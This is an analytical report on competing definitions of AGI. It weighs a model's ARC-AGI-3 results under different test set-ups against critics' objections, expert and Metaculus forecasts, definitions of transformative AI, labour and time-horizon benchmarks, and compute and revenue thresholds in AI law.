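| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The difference comes from what the model retains between requests. Suppose Astra works out that pressing a certain switch lengthens a bar. In the standard set-up, its hidden reasoning disappears after each request, so it has to write the rule in its notes or discover it again later. Rediscovering the rule can take extra moves, and the test measures how few moves a player needs. With the adapter, Astra can go back to its earlier reasoning. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every level of effort, and in the cases Astra solved both ways, they used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text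 a model processes).

Astra's worst score with the adapter is 34 points above its best score without it, so memory mattered far more than reasoning effort. The adapter is a memory aid and, according to ARC Prize, contains no solutions to the games. The 99.9% score therefore reflects Astra's own play, but with better recall than the standard set-up allows. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said that how a system stores memories, whether in a scratchpad or in some other way, is a detail as long as it can learn and adapt. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, deciding what to write down is part of the test. Brockman and ARC Prize differ over the test conditions, and neither position follows from the definition of AGI.

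Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by The Next Web, says the site's own launch coverage did too. Sol's score came from the standard set-up, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that set-up, which is still a large improvement. The article also says that a rival model, Claude Opus 5, scored 30.2% but cleared every level when it used software built by Nvidia. Good supporting software can evidently hide large differences between models, so the standard scores are better for ranking them.

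ARC Prize did not declare AGI, for two reasons. It expects a future AGI to solve all the games in the standard set-up, which Astra did not do. Even a perfect score would not be enough, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Other models soon had near-perfect scores like Astra's. By 20 November, ARC Prize's results page listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for a version of Google's Gemini 4 and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The page doesn't give the set-up for each figure. Anyone who considers Astra an AGI because of this test would have to say the same of at least three other models.

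### Replies from critics

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that success on eight of them would be "strong evidence" of generality. They describe four tasks as suited to ordinary adults, two to experts and four to the most proficient people, which appears to match the order of their list:

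| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

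The bet between Marcus and Brundage sets some unusually clear test conditions. A panel of judges decides the result, each task may use roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, and the tasks must not need ten completely separate systems. If AI succeeds by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

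Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The threshold of eight tasks out of ten supports this objection, since hardly any living person could reach it, and a machine that managed all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the hardest four. The objection matters less if the list is used as Marcus and Brundage described it, as strong evidence of generality rather than a requirement for it. A machine that managed only six might still be generally intelligent. Marcus published the list twenty months before Astra, so he did not raise the bar in response to it. But Forrester notes that Marcus had also helped to develop the definition based on ten mental abilities, and his earlier proposals included physical tasks, so he too has had several standards to choose from.

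Ben Goertzel, who edited the first book on AGI, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do on his own. This is a weak objection to calling Astra human-level AGI, because Goertzel is harder to match than the median adult, though it would be a strong one if AGI had to exceed people. He also complained that Astra lacks a creative spark. That objection is about what to measure, and he offers no test for creativity.

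Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how current machines learn. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn and reason much better after reading far less. Astra's results don't resolve this objection. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average than the human baseline, but that figure counts only experience gained during the game, not the vast amount of text used in training. Bach also objects to the computing power that models use for even simple queries. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a person's brain activity during a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents. Astra clearly fails Bach's standard, but so would any machine that learned as well as a person and needed to read as much.

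Two Australian researchers gave Information Age different reasons for doubting that Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was sure that it would fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. His standard requires AGI to have every human mental ability, so a single such failure would disqualify a machine. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said she did not believe that Astra had achieved AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. Her reason supports withholding judgment rather than concluding that Astra is not AGI.

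### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which has its own journal and conference on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. These included the imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, Wozniak's coffee test, the Levels of AGI, the ten tasks from Marcus's bet, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. The society concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. Astra's results provided evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but other dimensions had not been directly evaluated.

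The scores it collected are uneven. Astra got 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. It got 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 describes as closer to real office processes. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society cites evidence from earlier GPT models, which is a reasonable guide to what a stronger successor could do but doesn't measure Astra itself.

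The society also asked which system an announcement is about. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society considers this relevant to what OpenAI is developing, but warns that Astra does not necessarily have abilities that were demonstrated across several systems.

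An unreleased model can count as AGI under the Levels of AGI framework, which disregards deployment, but not under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which requires the system to be commercially available. The charter's plural "systems" might let a company combine its models' abilities, whereas the singular "a system" in the former Microsoft contract would not. If the judges of the Marcus-Brundage bet accepted the proof as a Nobel-level discovery, they would still have to decide whether a single model had accomplished enough of the other tasks. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the company's permission, so a company that bases an announcement on one is asking people to accept its own measurements.

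### A framework for judging the claims

Aguilera Briones designed a procedure in 2026 for deciding whether a definition of AGI is fit to settle public disputes. The first step is to group definitions into five families by what they measure: performance on tasks, replacement of human labour, position on a scale of capability, a profile of mental abilities, or efficiency in learning skills. Those who hold a sixth, "deflationary" position decline to give a yes-or-no verdict.

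It then scores a representative definition from each of the five families as low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. Can competent people turn it into a test and agree on the result?
2. Does it require breadth, with the range of tasks fixed before anyone sees the machine's results?
3. Does it say whether the machine must set its own goals?
4. Does it specify the humans or other standard for comparison?
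5. Does it keep the same meaning over time, without changes after the results are known?

OpenAI's charter is rated "partial" on all five criteria. On the fourth, for example, it names human workers but does not specify which occupations count, how much supervision is allowed or at what cost. Task-performance definitions are rated "low" on breadth, autonomy and comparison, because the person making the claim can choose favourable tasks. Aguilera Briones does not add up the scores, because a total would hide the disagreements that the procedure is meant to expose.

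The last step is an audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies success, whether anyone outside can check or appeal, and who may revise the definition. In the case of Brockman's statement, he wrote no criterion, his company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he left certification to each reader. ARC Prize wrote its test, ran it and can replace it, which gives one organisation a lot of authority, though not the company that built the model. The audit is a record of such interests and does not infer motives from them.

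Aguilera Briones chose criteria suited to settling disputes and acknowledges that other purposes would call for different weights. A regulator who wants early warning, for instance, may prefer a definition that sometimes triggers too soon. One person assigned the scores, and no one has yet tested whether a second rater would agree.

The demonstration used evidence from 2024 and 2025, before Astra. The verdicts below extend the same families to Astra:

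| Family and definition | Verdict on Astra | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance: beats a well-educated adult on many mental tasks | Met | 97.6% on very hard mathematics; fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, with the adapter |
| Labour: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Undetermined | Benchmarks sample tasks, not whole occupations; 41.4% on AutomationBench suggests that the answer is no |
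| Capability scale: "competent AGI", at least the median skilled adult (Levels of AGI) | Undetermined | The scores above are percentages of tasks, not rankings against skilled adults |
| Mental abilities: 100% across ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Undetermined | Success at mathematics and games covers only some of the ten; GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with zero for storing memories |
| Learning efficiency: acquires any skill a human can, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Not met in the standard set-up; undetermined with the adapter | 62.7% on games that people can solve; 99.9% with the adapter, but on one kind of task |
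| Deflationary: no yes-or-no verdict | None | Altman's and Johnson's remarks fit this position |

In Aguilera Briones's demonstration, the claim that AGI had arrived failed under both the capability scale and the mental-abilities definition. Here, both verdicts are undetermined because the evidence is missing, so the change does not indicate progress. The evidence changed most for learning efficiency, because scores on ARC Prize's puzzles rose steeply between 2025 and Astra's launch.

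A second rater could reasonably dispute at least two of these verdicts. They might mark the labour definition as not met because of tests that use real paid projects, such as the Remote Labor Index. If they also shared Brockman's view of memory, they might ignore the standard set-up and call learning efficiency simply undetermined. The two raters would then agree on only four of the six rows, despite using the same published evidence.

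## How changing definitions affect forecasts of transformative AI

The definition of AGI in a forecast can stay vague for years because there is no system to test yet, whereas anyone who disputed the claims about Astra could test the model. Many AGI forecasts are really about jobs or economic growth, which depend on much more than what a machine can do.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

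Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, divide the arrival of advanced AI into three stages:

- Capability: a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- Deployment: widely used products or workflows include that ability, but the effects on society are still small.
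- Transformation: AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries on a large scale.

AI researchers usually forecast what AI systems will be able to do, while economists usually forecast how much those systems will change the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

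The gaps between stages can be long. American factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will take as long, because software spreads quickly (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and capable AI might help with its own deployment. But the number of users is a weak measure of deployment, because it includes people who only ask a chatbot for recipes as well as people who have it manage their company's accounts.

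People often use evidence about one stage to support a claim about another. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing a chart of AI completing longer and longer software tasks, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office workforce. The chart measures only capability, and only on software tasks. The opposite mistake is to cite flat productivity figures as proof that AI can't do the work, when employers may not have reorganised around it yet.

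Investment is also easy to misread. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that the major AI firms committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment in 2025, and that demand from AI has pushed up the prices of consumer electronics. These economic effects are real, but they come from building AI and would have occurred even if nobody had found a use for it.

Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake themselves. They write that full automation of labour (FAOL), one of the two milestones in the surveys by Grace and colleagues, requires economic deployment as well as capability. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues also define the other milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in two ways, as outperforming humans at every task and as carrying out most professions as well as a typical human.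 The second is a much lower standard and comes from Müller and Bostrom's older survey.

### What "transformative AI" means

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Roughly, it is AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

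- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that people come to see as the main cause of such a change.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main cause of such a change, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

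The rough definition concerns transformation, but the detailed one, about jobs, concerns only capability, so a machine could meet it before any employer had bought the machine. Karnofsky accepts that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he expects AI that meets the detailed one to meet the rough one too. Fixing the set of jobs at 2016 is a good precaution, because otherwise the standard would rise as people moved into jobs that machines could not yet do. The choice between jobs and wages also matters, because office workers in rich countries account for a larger share of the world's wages than of its jobs. Software could therefore become capable of work that earns half of all wages well before it could do half of all jobs.

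AI can be transformative under these definitions without being AGI. A system that only sped up science might qualify. Conversely, an AGI might never meet the rough definition if it were too expensive to use or if governments kept it out of most workplaces.

Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered its definition misunderstood it, partly because of talk of a "4th industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that consultants were already discussing how AI was transforming business, and that others compared its future impact to that of electricity, but judges that such effects fall far short of Karnofsky's standard. A company that used AI to cut its costs by a fifth could honestly call it transformative in this weaker sense. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters often make Karnofsky's standard measurable by requiring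 a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. An increase from 3% to 30% a year would shorten the time world output takes to double from about 23 years to under three.

### A shift of 117 years

The surveys by Grace and colleagues asked experts about two milestones: full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns every occupation, and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns every task. The median forecast for FAOL in the 2022 survey was 2164, and the median for HLMI a year later was 2047. Comparing these two dates would wrongly suggest that experts had moved their forecast for when machines could take over human work forward by 117 years in a single year.

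| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 2164 | 2116 | 48 |
| Every task (HLMI) | 2060 | 2047 | 13 |
| Gap between the definitions | 104 years | 69 years | |

We can divide the 117 years between changed beliefs and a changed definition in two ways. If we move from the 2022 survey to the 2023 survey first, FAOL moves from 2164 to 2116, which is 48 years of changed belief. Switching from FAOL to HLMI within the 2023 survey adds 69 years of changed definition. If we switch definitions first, within the 2022 survey, the date moves from 2164 to 2060, which is 104 years of changed definition. Moving to the 2023 survey then shifts HLMI from 2060 to 2047, which is only 13 years of changed belief.

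The answers differ because the gap between the definitions shrank by 35 years from one survey to the next. Those 35 years come from changing the survey and the definition together, so how they are divided between the two depends on which change is made first. Averaging the two calculations gives 30.5 years of changed belief, although neither forecast moved by that amount.

The forecast date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, and the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier. Only comparisons that use the same definition can show whether beliefs changed, and even these are imperfect because the two surveys had different respondents. The 48-year shift is also less reliable than the 13-year shift, because dates more than a century away depend heavily on the shape of the curves that researchers fit to the answers.

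Experts' forecasts differ even when they use the same definition. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30%. Both groups were predicting the same event, so they disagreed about AI's progress, not a definition.

### Two questions on Metaculus

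Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts and publishes resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling each question. Two of its best-known questions are about when general AI will be devised. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets an easier standard than *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020).

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
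|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win silver in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on sentences that take common sense to interpret | 90% on average across many exam subjects, and at least 75% in each |
| Technical skill | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 90% of interview-level programming problems |
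| Learning or physical skill | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a complicated model car |
| Comparator | Easy for a typical college-educated person | Possible for at least some people |

Both questions require a single unified system. A public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers or the vote of a small committee can resolve the general question. The developers, who have the most to gain, could therefore settle it with their own statement if it is credible.

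These are some of the median dates the forecasters have given:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not available | About 2070 |
| Early 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| November 2026 | Not available | April 2030 |

Metaculus still listed both questions as open in the second half of 2026. The general question was open in November, when its forecast date was 15 April 2030, 11 days after the date of 4 April 2030 shown in early 2025. In between, the forecast had moved more than three years later and then moved back. The expected wait fell from about five years to less than three and a half because nearly two years had passed.

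Forecasts that use identical criteria can still give different dates. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, copies the criteria of Metaculus's general question but shows an expected year of 2036. Manifold's figure is an average, whereas Metaculus publishes a median. If a forecaster thought 2028, 2030 and 2050 equally likely, the median would be 2030 and the average 2036. The two sites also have different forecasters, so this may explain only part of the difference.

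The forecasts can also look contradictory. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence about 28 months later, in about January 2030, but they did not expect general AI until November 2030. One reason is that general AI has to build a model car, while a superintelligence might be unable to handle physical objects. Another is that only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence, compared with 1,900 for general AI, and adding medians from different groups is unreliable.

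Much of the argument about these questions is about their wording. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the general definition too strict, because robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, but also too lenient, because it does not test long projects or new scientific ideas. A model could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The weak question originally defined "an artificial general intelligence", but Metaculus now uses "weakly general AI system" in the title. A chart of "Metaculus's AGI forecast" since 2020 is therefore ambiguous unless it identifies the question it follows. The Loebner criterion was also unclear about how hard the judges should try. Metaculus's administrators decided that it meant an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in past contests had asked tricky questions. Someone who had pictured a casual chat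 could reasonably have thought that chatbots had already passed.

The SAT condition requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet, so a model could answer every question correctly and still fail to qualify. It is also unclear how many forecasters have read the conditions, and precise criteria are of little use if people forecast from the question's title alone.

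Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting question must be narrower than the general idea of AGI to be checkable, which probably makes forecast dates earlier. Metaculus's forecast of 2030 and the expert panel's of 2050 are hard to compare because only the Metaculus question requires physical skill and only the panel's covers nearly all office work.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of capability will bring sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. An explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb changed world politics at once. They expect AGI to arrive without such a clear sign or such immediate effects. In their view, a capability has little economic effect until businesses develop products, retrain workers and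 reorganise, and governments adapt laws. This took decades with electricity and computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether they concern a system's effects on the world, its inner workings or its behaviour in tests, and find a fault in each kind. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its effects, because whether a machine outperforms people at most valuable work depends on what society lets it do. For example, an AI can't outperform medical researchers if nobody allows it to run large experiments on patients. Inner workings are hard to observe. Behaviour in tests is easy to observe, but developers can train a system for the tests without making it useful elsewhere. They conclude that people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect.

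Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the economy is strong, but they also say that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. When they wrote, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology still depended on such a declaration. Dangerous abilities can also matter long before a system is deployed. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on capability, and labour policy on observed economic effects. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people can limit the power they give a capable system, but that is true only as long as the limits work.

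People often take AGI forecasts seriously despite these problems because the dates have moved earlier under every definition. 80,000 Hours finds that every group of forecasters it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years. Sarma and colleagues describe this shift as robust across HLMI, FAOL and the Metaculus criteria, though they consider the exact dates unreliable. Some past forecasts also appear to have been too late. In 2022, AI researchers expected AI to be unable to write simple Python code until around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

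This is good evidence that experts now expect capabilities sooner. It is weaker evidence that several methods independently agree, because survey respondents and Metaculus users see the same new models and read each other's forecasts. The trend also depends on the period, since the FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, and Metaculus's date for general AI moved later during 2025. The reply also does not address most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they expect capabilities to keep increasing. To answer them, someone would have to show that the delay between capability and economic effect is getting shorter.

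### How to judge a claim

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* warns that goals nobody has specified lead to claims nobody can refute. A vague claim can often be repaired, in six steps:

1. Find the definition. Look for it in the speaker's own words, and if there is none, say so before supplying one.
2. Fill in the missing parts: what is measured, the threshold, the comparator and the test conditions.
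3. Name the stage, which may be capability, deployment or transformation.
4. Choose evidence for that stage. A benchmark cannot show that employers have changed how they work.
5. Test the verdict under rival definitions. If it changes, report which definition it depends on.
6. Fix the criteria in advance, including the date, the data source and who decides.

### "AGI will transform the economy by 2030"

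The claim contains no definition, so we have to borrow one. The Forecasting Research Institute's is a good choice because it specifies the measure (non-physical work), the threshold (90% of tasks in each occupation), the comparator (a professional at the 90th percentile) and a maximum cost. "By 2030" could mean by the start or the end of that year, a difference of one year out of about four. Here it means the end. "Transform" refers to the third stage, but people usually support the claim with evidence about the first.

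The Remote Labor Index is some of the best evidence of how well AI can do paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often judges consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

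That is a large improvement in thirteen months, and it is evidence that AI progress extends beyond exam questions. But completing 41.3% of projects successfully doesn't mean the agent could take over 41.3% of freelancers' jobs, because a client who commissions ten projects from it can expect about four good ones and has to check all ten to find them. The score is also well below the institute's 90%, and it compares the agent with whichever professional did the project, who may not be near the 90th percentile.

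Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* how METR, which evaluates AI models, calculates a model's time horizon. Researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, estimate how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and find the task length at which that chance is 50%. A horizon of 27 hours therefore means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, though the model may finish much faster.

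METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in autumn 2027.

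Time horizons also depend on the success rate required. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% reliability. The 27-hour figure uses a different success rate and different tasks, so the ninefold difference between the two does not measure improvement over six months. Both figures concern capability, largely in software, rather than how much work employers have handed over to AI.

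The relevant evidence for transformation is what has happened to output. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when the accompanying stock market boom is included. The effect is small partly because GDP excludes imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported chips, the construction adds only $30 million to GDP. Like the investment figures from the New York Fed, these estimates measure the building of AI, not the work AI does. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

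Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a more optimistic view, based on a doubling in productivity growth in 2025. This view relies on the "J-curve", the idea that measured productivity lags while companies reorganise around a new technology and rises later as they benefit from it. The explanation may be right, but it fits both low and high productivity, so testing it requires a date by which the gains should be visible. One year of strong growth is not enough to attribute the rise to AI.

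The verdict on the claim depends on what "transform" means:

| Meaning of "transform the economy" | Stage | Verdict for the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do work that earned over half of world wages in 2016, at similar cost (Karnofsky) | Capability | Possible. Office work is advancing quickly, and physical work is the main obstacle |
| Most large employers have given whole occupations to AI | Deployment | Undetermined. Benchmarks don't measure it |
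| The share of Americans in work falls by a third | Transformation | Unlikely so soon |
| World economic growth rises tenfold | Transformation | Very unlikely |

The last two verdicts draw on forecasts by Metaculus users. They expected that five years after AGI arrived, 39.7% of Americans would have jobs, compared with roughly 60% now, and the world economy would be growing by 7.4% a year. That would transform employment, but growth would be nowhere near ten times faster. Narayanan and Kapoor note that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3%. The users expected general AI in 2030, so their forecasts describe about 2035. The figures are rough because only 28 people answered the question about employment and 35 the one about growth.

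A checkable version of the claim might read: "US output per hour worked will grow by at least 6% in both 2029 and 2030, according to the figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes in March 2031." That is about three times the usual rate. Requiring total output to grow as well would exclude a recession in which output per hour rises because companies dismiss their least productive workers. The prediction no longer mentions AGI, so nobody can change whether it came true by redefining the term. If growth did reach that rate, showing that AI caused it would take a separate study.

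### Thresholds in law

Several laws use quantities that officials can look up, so no official has to decide whether a model is AGI. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses the $500 million threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

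Sarma and colleagues consider computing thresholds crude but attractive because they are comparatively easy to observe. The same amount of computing can produce models of very different ability, a developer can stop just short of the limit, and outsiders may be unable to check the figure. Revenue is easier to verify but is an even weaker measure of what a model can do. Both kinds of threshold are a reasonable way to decide who must publish a safety plan, but crossing one is not evidence that AGI is near.

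Sarma and colleagues suggest other triggers for governments to reassess their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. The software trigger would be fairly easy to test, but testing the research trigger would require deciding whether "half" refers to researchers' hours, tasks or results.
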